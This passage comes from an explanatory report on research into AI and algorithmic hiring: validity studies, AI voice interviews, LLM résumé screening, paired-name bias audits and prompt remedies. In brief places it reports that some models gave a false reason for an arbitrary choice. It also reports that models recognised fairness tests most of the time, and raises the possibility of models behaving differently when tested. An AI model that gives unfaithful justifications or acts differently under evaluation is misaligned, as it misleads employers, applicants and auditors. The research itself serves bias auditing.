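The researchers knew who was hired but not who received an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would therefore appear to have overruled the test. The researchers tried to account for this, for instance by checking that the result held where green applicants were plentiful.

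The choice of outcome is a more serious limit. Hoffman and colleagues used length of stay because turnover is expensive in this kind of work and because they had the figure for everyone. The vendor had also promised in its marketing to improve it. They had a direct measure of output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms, and the test's effect on it was small and statistically insignificant. The study is therefore good evidence that the test found people who would stay, but much weaker evidence that it found people who were better at the job. The researchers also pointed out that their results don't show that employers in more complex lines of work should ignore their managers.

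### An algorithm that takes chances on unfamiliar applicants

A model trained on past hires has the most data on the kinds of people the firm has already hired. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared such a model with one designed to learn about other kinds of applicants. They used 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in business and data analysis. Recruiters rejected 95% of these applicants on their résumés alone.

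The conventional model ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance for an applicant from a familiar university, give or take 2 points, and a 17% chance for one with an unusual background, give or take 6. Ranking them by the top of each range puts the second applicant ahead, 23% to 22%. The model then updates its estimates with the result of the interview, so a wrong estimate uses up one interview but improves later estimates.

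| Who chooses the interviewees | Estimated share eventually hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

Both models also selected more women than the recruiters did. Li and colleagues concluded that the firm could interview a more diverse group and waste fewer interviews, because its recruiters were so far from the best achievable result. Choosing between the two models still involved a trade-off, since the hiring rate was five percentage points lower with the model that explored.

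These figures come from historical records, not from running the models on live applicants. Many of the people whom the models preferred had never been interviewed, so the researchers used three methods to estimate how they would have done. All three favoured the models. First, the researchers looked only at applicants who were interviewed, and found that high model scores went with being hired while the recruiters' apparent preferences did not. Second, they inferred the results of the other applicants from interviewed applicants with similar résumés, which produced the hiring rates in the table. Third, they used the firm's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. The applicants whom strict recruiters chose did no better than those whom lenient recruiters chose, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting talent that the data missed.

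In this study, a "good" applicant is one who received a job offer and accepted it, so the models would have learned any prejudice the interviewers had. The researchers had data on performance ratings and promotions for only a small number of employees. That evidence favoured the models, but Li and colleagues called it noisy.

The exploring model would also raise legal questions. Black and Hispanic applicants, counted as one group, made up 13% of the pool, so they would have been about twice as likely as everyone else to get an interview. The main version used race and sex as inputs. A version without them still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

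### Seventy thousand applicants and an AI interviewer

Random assignment avoids much of this guesswork. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that fills customer-service jobs in the Philippines for American and European firms. The company randomly assigned each of 67,056 eligible applications, out of 70,884 in total, to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Human recruiters reviewed every interview, together with a language and reasoning test, and decided whom to hire; the agent did not score applicants.

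| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Compared with the human interviews, the AI interviews increased offers by 12%, starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. Retention rose because more people started; among those who did, 82% were still there after a month in both groups. The extra hires are useful to a company that cannot find enough staff. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the productivity of the hired workers did not decline.

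The extra offers may reflect better information, since the median AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five for the median human interview. But recruiters knew who had conducted each interview, and they may have marked the AI's interviews more generously than their own. They gave the AI's interviews an average score of 2.01 out of 3, compared with 1.90 for human interviews, although applicants in the AI group did slightly worse on the language test. When deciding on offers, recruiters gave less weight to interviews the AI had conducted.

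In a survey afterwards, 3.30% of applicants in the AI group reported discrimination because of their gender, compared with 5.98% in the human group. The difference is statistically significant but fragile, because only 14% of the people invited completed the survey and only 22 applicants in the human group reported such discrimination. The reports also describe how applicants felt about the interview, so they cannot show whether recruiters treated men's and women's interviews alike when making offers.

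PSG judged hires by whether they started the job and whether they stayed a month. The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian became the company's Chief AI Economist, an unpaid position. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment systems, notes that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Of the AI interviews, 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine, and 7% had technical failures.

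When PSG let applicants choose between the AI and a person, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person. A follow-up with the same company found that offering the choice helped employers and highly skilled applicants but disadvantaged less experienced ones, according to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*.

### Games and recorded interviews

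There is little public evidence on whether game scores predict job performance, and the outside audit of pymetrics did not examine this. To check, a client would have to compare the scores of the people it hired with their later performance. If it had hired only people the model recommended, it would again have only a narrow range of scores to compare.

The good record of structured interviews comes from interviews scored by people. Vendors of video assessments can cite that record because their applicants also all answer the same questions, but software that scores answers from word choice or other features is a new measure and needs its own evidence. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on how recorded interviews and AI assessment affect applicants and employers during recruitment. Effects on recruitment, such as who applies or who gets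 an offer, do not show whether applicants with higher scores do better work.

An automated interview also selects for people willing to complete it. In the experiments in *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of invited applicants completed an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. Those who did may have wanted the job more, and if they later turn out to be good employees, their motivation may explain it better than their answers. To address this, one experiment included only the 1,108 people who had finished the interview and varied whether the recruiter saw the AI's report on them.

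### Language models that read résumés

Researchers have tested language models mainly on a simpler task, recognising the better of two résumés. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) started from 186 real job descriptions. They had a language model write a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements, then made a weaker version by removing one to three required qualifications and a stronger one by adding one to three preferred ones. The right answer was known because the better candidate had every qualification the other had and more. Other pairs had identical qualifications and differed only in wording and signs of race or sex, so the right answer was to decline to choose.

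The figures below are for software engineering jobs. The real résumés came from an online forum, with names and other identifying details removed.

| Model | Picks the better candidate, invented résumés | Picks the better candidate, real résumés | Declines to choose between equals, invented résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 81% | 37% |
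| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 66% | 18% |

Gemma was good at identifying the better candidate but usually picked one even when neither was better. Llama 3.3 often made no choice even when one candidate was plainly stronger. Some models gave a false reason for an arbitrary choice, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. All of them did worse when the differences were small. When the candidates differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 90% of the time and GPT-4o-mini little more than half the time.

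All nine models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger, newer ones did best, so current models probably do better. But Castleman and colleagues describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient. Real applicants rarely differ as neatly as those in the test. When one has the degree and another has the experience, the test has no right answer.

A model that recognises qualifications can also change its decision when an applicant describes them differently. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reworded résumés without changing the skills in them. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest validity of the language models tested, 0.781 on the study's scale, but higher validity did not bring more stable decisions. Two keyword-matching methods changed their decisions in only 4% and 5% of cases, far less often than the language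 models. This doesn't show that keyword matching is better at picking out good workers, because a method can make the same wrong decision each time.

The most detailed recent test is *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026), an audit covering 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. It used 15 versions of a résumé for each job, made by adding or removing qualifications. Fifteen experts in the relevant fields agreed with the resulting order of merit 81% of the time. Four language models then evaluated the 210 résumés 20 times each, in several formats.

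Scores from 0 to 100 were the most sensitive to changes in qualifications, and yes-or-no decisions the least. MiniMax-M3 gave one software engineer's résumé an average score of 72, and 59.5 when three required skills were missing, but it recommended the applicant every time in both cases. When the researchers asked directly whether each required qualification was present, the models detected a missing one 26% to 87% of the time, depending on the model.

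The same score meant different things from different models. The pass mark that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. An employer that switched models and kept a pass mark of 60 could therefore change its standard without noticing.

All four models made a different error when comparing two résumés side by side: they chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger one less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the strongest did best when it came last.

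Roy and colleagues state that their experiments do not establish whether the scores predict job performance. The other two résumé tests do not establish this either. An employer could find out with the year-long study that suits any other test, but the vendor might well have replaced the model before the study finished.

### Arbitrary without a gap, accurate with one

Because of the order effect, a hiring system can be arbitrary and still pass a test for group gaps. Suppose a company gives a model résumés in pairs, in random order, and the model tends to choose the second. Men and women come second equally often, so their selection rates will be about the same and the impact ratio will be close to 1. But many stronger applicants will lose because their résumés came first. A tester can find this fault, which selection rates don't reveal, by swapping the order of the résumés and running them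 again.

By contrast, the conventional model in the study by Li and colleagues had the best hiring rate of the three methods but would have interviewed Black and Hispanic applicants at about 0.29 times the rate of everyone else. Both results are possible because a hiring rate covers only the people a model selects and doesn't count the good applicants it leaves out.

A good overall correlation can also hide a score's failure for one group. A score might have a correlation of 0.4 with performance for 870 applicants from one group and none for 130 from another. If the groups are otherwise alike, the correlation for everyone together is about 0.35, and the employer may conclude that the test works. Only separate correlations for each group would show that the score does no better than chance for the smaller one, and often there are too few people to calculate them. Over more than three years,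 the company that Li and colleagues studied hired about 0.6% of its applicants, and fewer than 30 of those hires, under 5%, were Black or Hispanic.

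## Experiments that change only the applicant's identity

A score can predict performance reasonably well and still depend on the applicant's name. Comparing men's and women's selection rates can't show whether a particular woman would have scored higher as a man, because the men and women who apply for a job also differ in experience, schooling and other ways. In a paired test, researchers remove those differences by submitting applications that are identical except for a signal of identity, usually the name, and comparing the results. They assign the names at random, so a consistent difference over many applications can only come from the name.

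Paired tests provide the most direct evidence on equal treatment, but they cannot detect unjustified exclusion. A filter that rejects everyone with an employment gap would pass because it would reject both versions of the résumé.

### The human baseline

In the best-known paired test, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés (*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, 2004). They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés. In each pair, one résumé had a name such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a name such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped any that people in a street survey did not link with the expected race.

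Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.67. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate for white names from 8.5% to 10.8%. For Black names, the rate rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could have been due to chance.

A single employer's response in such a test is very weak evidence of discrimination, because an employer that called only Emily might have called only Lakisha on another day. At 88% of the adverts, applicants with white names and applicants with Black names did equally well, nearly always because the employer called nobody. Applicants with white names did better at 8.4% of adverts, and those with Black names did better at 3.5%. The evidence of discrimination is the difference between those last two figures.

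Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), repeated the test with 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The impact ratio was 0.92, so these employers would pass the four-fifths rule on average, but the gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the researchers identified 23 companies that were very likely to be discriminating against Black applicants. Men and women did equally well overall, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Applicants over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to hear back.

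These applications went through the companies' online portals, so software may have made some of the decisions in the "human" baseline. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little between the vendors that ran the hiring websites, and concluded that screening algorithms probably did not explain the differences between companies.

Both studies measured invitations, not job offers, and both used names as a stand-in for race. A name can also suggest social class, and many Black Americans have names that do not signal race. Neither study found much sign that employers were reacting to class. Kline and colleagues, for example, could not detect a difference in how employers responded to different distinctively Black names of the same sex.

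### Conflicting results from early language models

When researchers began giving paired résumés to language models, they got contradictory results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. According to the summary in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), the models favored White-associated names in 85% of comparisons, and Black men did worst. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) notes that the models favored women's names in only 11% of comparisons between women's and men's names.

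An, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked chatbot-style models, including GPT-4o, to score about 361,000 résumés. The models gave women higher scores than men, and gave Black men lower scores. Other studies from the same period found that models favoured minority applicants, and one found that the direction of the preference depended on whether the model was choosing a candidate or setting a salary.

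These studies used different models, résumés, names and questions, so it is impossible to tell which of these differences caused their conflicting results. They also tested models that developers have since replaced. Two studies from 2026 used newer models and better controls.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design of Kline and colleagues but replaced the employers with language models. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and only their names suggested different races. Each model read one application at a time, with instructions to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

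If both applicants in a pair get the same answer, the pair contains no information about which name the model favours. The researchers therefore counted the discordant pairs, in which one applicant gets a yes and the other a no. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted just the white applicant in 953 pairs and just the Black applicant in 443. Dividing the difference by the total number of pairs gives the gap in callback rates:

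(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

To check whether chance could explain such an imbalance, the researchers used McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of discordant pairs in each direction. If the model had no preference, b and c would be about equal, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, χ² is 509² / 1,396, or about 186.

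The table gives the results for all 14 models. Gaps are in percentage points, and "weak" marks gaps that could be due to chance after accounting for the number of models tested.

| Model | Release | Yes answers, race test | Yes to white name only | Yes to Black name only | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | White +2.12 | Men +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | None clear | Women +5.80 |
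| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | Black +0.61 | Women +1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | Black +3.01 | Women +0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | 428 | 467 | None clear | Women +0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | Black +0.37 (weak) | None clear |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | None clear | Women +0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | Black +1.04 | Women +2.12 |
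| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | 404 | 571 | Black +0.70 | Women +0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | 786 | 881 | Black +0.40 (weak) | No result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | Black +1.04 | Women +0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | None clear | None clear |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | Black +0.67 | Women +0.18 (weak) |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | Black +1.60 | Women +0.67 |

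(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.)

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names by about as much as the large employers did. Gao and colleagues wrote that its gap exceeded the human gap, which they gave as 1.6 points, but Kline and colleagues' own figure is 2.1. Of the later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, nine clearly favoured women, and none clearly favoured white names or men. The gender results come from 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models.

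Only one of these gaps, Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women, would fail the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of about 0.79. The largest racial gap, for Llama 3.1 8B, corresponds to a ratio of about 0.93. But an employer that rejects someone for having a man's name is treating him differently because of his sex, whatever the ratio.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training of models to give acceptable answers first reversed the bias and then moved the models towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test it, since they never compared a model before and after such training. The evidence for the reversal also depends on a single model from 2023, and the move towards neutrality appears mainly in OpenAI's models. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, had the second-largest preference for Black names.

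GPT-oss-120b had almost no average racial gap, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 2,803 pairs, or 12% of the total. It accepted only 13% of applicants, so more than two-fifths of the white applicants it accepted had a Black counterpart whom it rejected, and the reverse was about as common. Some of this may have been random variation between requests, which the researchers could have measured by submitting the same name twice. The model accepted 45% of applicants in the gender test but only 13% in the race test, although the adverts and instructions were the same. The paper does not explain this difference, which is far larger than any effect of names in the study.

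### Five newer models and no surviving difference

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the wording and format of a paired test determine its result. Lukk (2026) had found in a study of charitable aid that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If the same happened in hiring, it could explain why earlier researchers disagreed.

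One experiment sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. The requests covered hiring, lending and emergency medical triage, with 12 basic profiles for each. Every profile appeared under 40 names, each signalling a sex and one of four races. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four.

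The researchers planned 36 comparisons, which would produce about two false alarms at the usual 5% threshold. After correcting for this, they found no statistically significant difference by race or sex in any of the three areas. In hiring, applicants with Black names got a yes 0.2 percentage points less often than those with white names, with a margin of error from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often. The reversal between rating and ranking did not appear either.

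A result like this is informative only if the test could have detected a difference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Its estimates for planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 were 0.08 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. So the analysis can detect a moderate bias in rankings but may miss a slight one.

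They also calculated the smallest effect that each part of the study had a four-in-five chance of detecting. This was about 0.5 percentage points for yes-or-no hiring decisions and 0.06 of a point on the five-point scale for hiring ratings. The hiring rankings were less sensitive at first, so the researchers collected 12,000 more placements, which let them rule out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four. They could not rule out similarly small penalties in lending or triage.

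### Position effects and recognised tests

The order in which applications were listed also affected the ranking. Among applications of varying quality, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of race or sex, although the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the effect of order was larger. By contrast, the models that Roy and colleagues tested tended to favour the résumé listed last. Employers therefore cannot assume that either position is better, and researchers who always list one group first could mistake an effect of order for an effect of race.

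Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of the same application under names associated with different races, and the models ranked all four equally every time. Afterwards, the researchers showed each model the request again and asked an open question about its purpose. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

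The models also gave equal ranks every time when the four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and their responses described that task as a fairness test just as often. The equal ranks therefore do not establish that the models were hiding a preference after detecting a test. A tie was a reasonable answer, because the instructions allowed ties and the applications contained the same qualifications. Such a test cannot show how a model would rank applicants whose qualifications differ.

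The researchers avoided this problem by pairing names with applications of different quality, balanced so that no race had better applications overall. The models described these disguised requests as fairness tests only 2% of the time. When the researchers offered "a test of fairness" as one of several answers, the models chose it 70% of the time, but they also chose it for 74% of similar requests that contained no racial contrast, so they were apparently reacting to its presence on the list.

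When given single applications, as in the study by Gao and colleagues, the models never gave that answer unprompted. This makes it less likely that the newer models in that study did well on race because they recognised the test, though the study used mostly different models and did not check whether they recognised it.

Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a bias that did not exist. When they reworded their instructions, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but in this part of the experiment the Black names were on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

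### How far the two studies disagree

Both studies contradict the claim that current language models generally penalise applicants with Black names. They differ on whether the models slightly favour such applicants, but this difference is smaller than it looks. Vohra and Ravikiran found that Black names raised hiring ratings by 0.047 points on the five-point scale, in the same direction as most of Gao and colleagues' results, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for 36 comparisons.

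Only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, appears in both studies. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by about one percentage point. If it had done the same in Vohra and Ravikiran's study and the other four models had shown no gap, the five-model average would have been about 0.2 points. That is at the edge of the study's margin of error, so a preference in one model could easily go undetected in the average.

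The choice of applicants probably matters more, because a name can only change a decision that is already close. Vohra and Ravikiran put ten names for each race on 12 résumés and had five models judge them, which gave 600 yes-or-no hiring decisions per race. A gap of 0.2 percentage points is therefore about one decision. The narrow margin of error also suggests that names hardly ever changed an answer, presumably because most of the 12 résumés were clear cases. Gao and colleagues used thousands of adverts, which would have produced many more close calls, and their models gave different answers in between 2% and 15% of pairs.

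Gao and colleagues therefore have better evidence that particular models have small preferences. Vohra and Ravikiran show why a test using one format and one set of résumés cannot establish whether a model is biased in general. Neither study gave the models much of the context that a real employer would supply. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates once they added realistic job details.

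Both studies also mostly switched off the models' ability to reason before answering. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, but this was a small, exploratory check. No published paired test appears to cover the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in the autumn of 2026.

Roy and colleagues extended the method to caste in India, testing MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-oss-120b. They submitted each résumé under 80 names, some with surnames common among the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects. The type of surname had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting. But for one software job, GPT-oss-120b scored the same résumé 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Other pairs differed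 as much in the opposite direction. Such errors can cancel out across a group and still lead to an individual applicant's rejection. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, so the examples are not typical.

### Salary estimates and descriptive words

A model can favour women at one stage of hiring and men at another. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made 12 versions of each, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models to estimate a salary for each version, once playing an ordinary recruiter and once playing a senior expert with fairness training.

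The male versions got higher average salary estimates from every model in both roles, by between 1% and 2.8%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899 a year. In Gao and colleagues' study, the same model favoured women by 1.85 points in interview decisions. An employer that checked only who got an interview would miss the lower salary estimates for women.

However, the versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. Keita and colleagues described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic", because people often write about men and women this way. To separate the two influences, they paired male names with the female wording, and female names with the male wording, in 300 of the résumés. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role that they tested. A male name and pronouns clearly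 raised it in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the total gap.

Most of these models are old, and the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, so the exact percentages may not apply to a current system. The experiment still shows how sex can affect a score after an employer removes names. If women and men describe the same work differently, or their referees do, a model may score them differently.

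The wording of a job advert may also affect how models score candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, changed the advert while keeping the candidates the same. They tested six small models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and DeepSeek families, each with at most eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Adverts full of words such as "competitive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and words such as "collaborative" partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not white.

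The racial result is clearer because each pair of adverts had the same job title. In the main gender experiment, the titles changed too, from jobs such as sales strategist to jobs such as patient care coordinator, so the models may have been reacting to the job. The researchers also stated each candidate's sex or race outright, and found that these labels were the main cause of the differences. An employer could avoid much of the problem by leaving them out.

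### Disability and dialect

Fewer paired tests cover disability, although research on human employers gives good reason to run them. Keita and colleagues cite a review of nearly all the correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020, which found that employers discriminated against disabled and older applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

Application forms often ask about disability for diversity monitoring. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) tested how the answer affects a language model's choice between candidates with the same sex, race, qualifications and experience. The models consistently favoured the candidate who reported no disability. Candidates who declined to answer also did worse than those who reported none, so withholding the answer did not fully protect them. An employer can prevent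 this by keeping the form out of the model's input, but that is harder when the résumé itself contains the information. Glazko and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower if it listed awards related to disability.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested an embedding model that ranks candidates by how closely they match a job. They added signals of sex, age, residence, language or disability to invented résumés. For every signal, changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within the researchers' tolerance. Some ranking measures were borderline, including one for the neutral résumés, which suggests ordinary instability. The study used only 100 basic candidates and five jobs, so it mainly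 demonstrates the method.

Dialect can reveal race even when an applicant's name does not. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Later work has focused on how models respond to the dialect itself. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), five of six models preferred to continue a message written in the dialect with a standard English sentence rather than an equally valid one in the dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models judged the writers of tweets in the dialect less favourably, both individually and in direct comparison, and that naming the dialect made the bias worse.

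Neither of the 2026 dialect studies involved hiring decisions, and most applicants write their résumés in standard English. Dialect bias is probably a greater risk in recorded interviews and chat-based screening, where software analyses the way people normally speak or write. A model that treats Black and white names alike could still mark down an applicant for her dialect, so passing a name test is weak evidence of equal treatment by race.

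### Models that prefer machine-written résumés

Researchers can use the same method to vary who wrote the text. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. Language models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of its contents. Each model then saw two summaries of the same person, in random order, and chose the stronger one.

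The models chose their own summaries far more often than the human ones. Xu and colleagues measured the bias as the chance that a model chose its own summary minus the chance that it chose the human one. This difference ranged from 67 to 82 percentage points across the main models. At 82 points, a model chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

To test whether the models had simply written better summaries, Xu and colleagues limited the length of the new versions and adjusted for features such as vocabulary, tone and closeness to the rest of the résumé. They also had 18 people judge a sample of the summaries without knowing who or what had written them, and compared the models' choices on that sample. A strong preference remained. These checks cannot capture everything that makes a summary good, but quality alone is unlikely to explain a bias of this size.

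Self-preference was less consistent when both summaries were written by models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over Llama 3.3 70B's by 69% and over GPT-4o's by 28%, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had no consistent preference for their own. For those two, the important difference seems to have been between human and machine writing.

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were between 23% and 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The advantage was greatest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. In the underlying experiment, the models had to choose one summary and saw only the summaries, with no job description. Differences in qualifications would probably reduce the effect in real screening. Apart from small updates, the models date from 2024 or earlier,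 and newer ones may behave differently.

Writing one's own résumé is not a protected characteristic, so this preference is not disparate treatment. It could still contribute to disparate impact if, for example, older applicants use chatbots less. An employer that calculated impact ratios might then see an age gap, but a paired test that changed only the date of birth would not detect it.

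## Experiments on ways to correct a biased recommendation

If a hiring system scores the same résumé differently under different names, the employer can tell the model not to discriminate, remove the details that identify applicants, alter the model's internal workings, or have a person check each recommendation. Researchers have tested all four remedies, mostly on language models. An employer that only writes prompts for a language model cannot add the fairness constraints that developers use when training a classifier.

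### Telling the model not to discriminate

An instruction takes almost no effort to add, and early results were encouraging. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 for 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, from job offers to tourist visas. The people in the questions differed only in age, race and sex. Without special instructions, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The researchers measured each preference on a scale where 0 means no difference from a 60-year-old white man and 1 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 73%.

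The researchers then added various statements to the end of the request, and two worked especially well. In one, they told the model that the law forbids considering protected characteristics. In the other, they told it that a technical quirk had forced the system to include the personal details, and asked it to decide as if it had seen a version without them. Each statement reduced the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%. The new decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model was not giving everyone the same answer. But the questions described each person in a paragraph rather than a résumé, and only two of the 70 concerned a job offer.

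In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such instructions in a more realistic hiring prompt. They put names associated with Black and white men and women on just over a hundred real IT résumés and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every request included one of four statements against bias: a short legal reminder, a stern warning adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a long statement about equal opportunity.

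With a bare request, the average racial gap was below 2 percentage points for all seven models. The researchers then added Meta's name, its office locations and the description of its culture from its careers page. The gaps grew to between 2 and 12 points, always in favour of Black candidates. Women also gained an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one. Meta's text included some language about diversity, but removing it from three models' prompts made little difference.

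No instruction worked best overall. With the legal reminder, GPT-4o had its smallest racial gap, 1.3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 had its largest, 11.3 points. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the average gaps to between 0 and 4 points, but they rose to between 5 and 8 points when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With this limit and one of the four instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of candidates with Black names and 6.3% of those with white names, an impact ratio of 0.5.

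Part of the explanation may be that the bare request was too easy. The open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, which left few decisions close enough for a name to matter. With Meta's details, Mistral Small accepted only 40% and had the largest gap. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o accepted only about three-quarters of candidates in the bare test, yet its gap was only about one point.

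Every request contained an instruction, so the experiment does not show how large the gaps would have been without one. The instructions may have narrowed the gaps, but not enough. Assigning the model a role is no more dependable. When Keita and colleagues told models to act as a senior HR expert instead of a regular recruiter, the gap between men's and women's salary estimates grew for some models and shrank for others.

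### Removing names and other details

If a model never receives a name, the name cannot affect its score. None of the other remedies offers this guarantee. Public employers often remove names, sex and nationality from applications for this reason, according to *Beyond the Name* (2026). But the guarantee covers only what they remove, and a language model can infer an applicant's background from the rest of the résumé.

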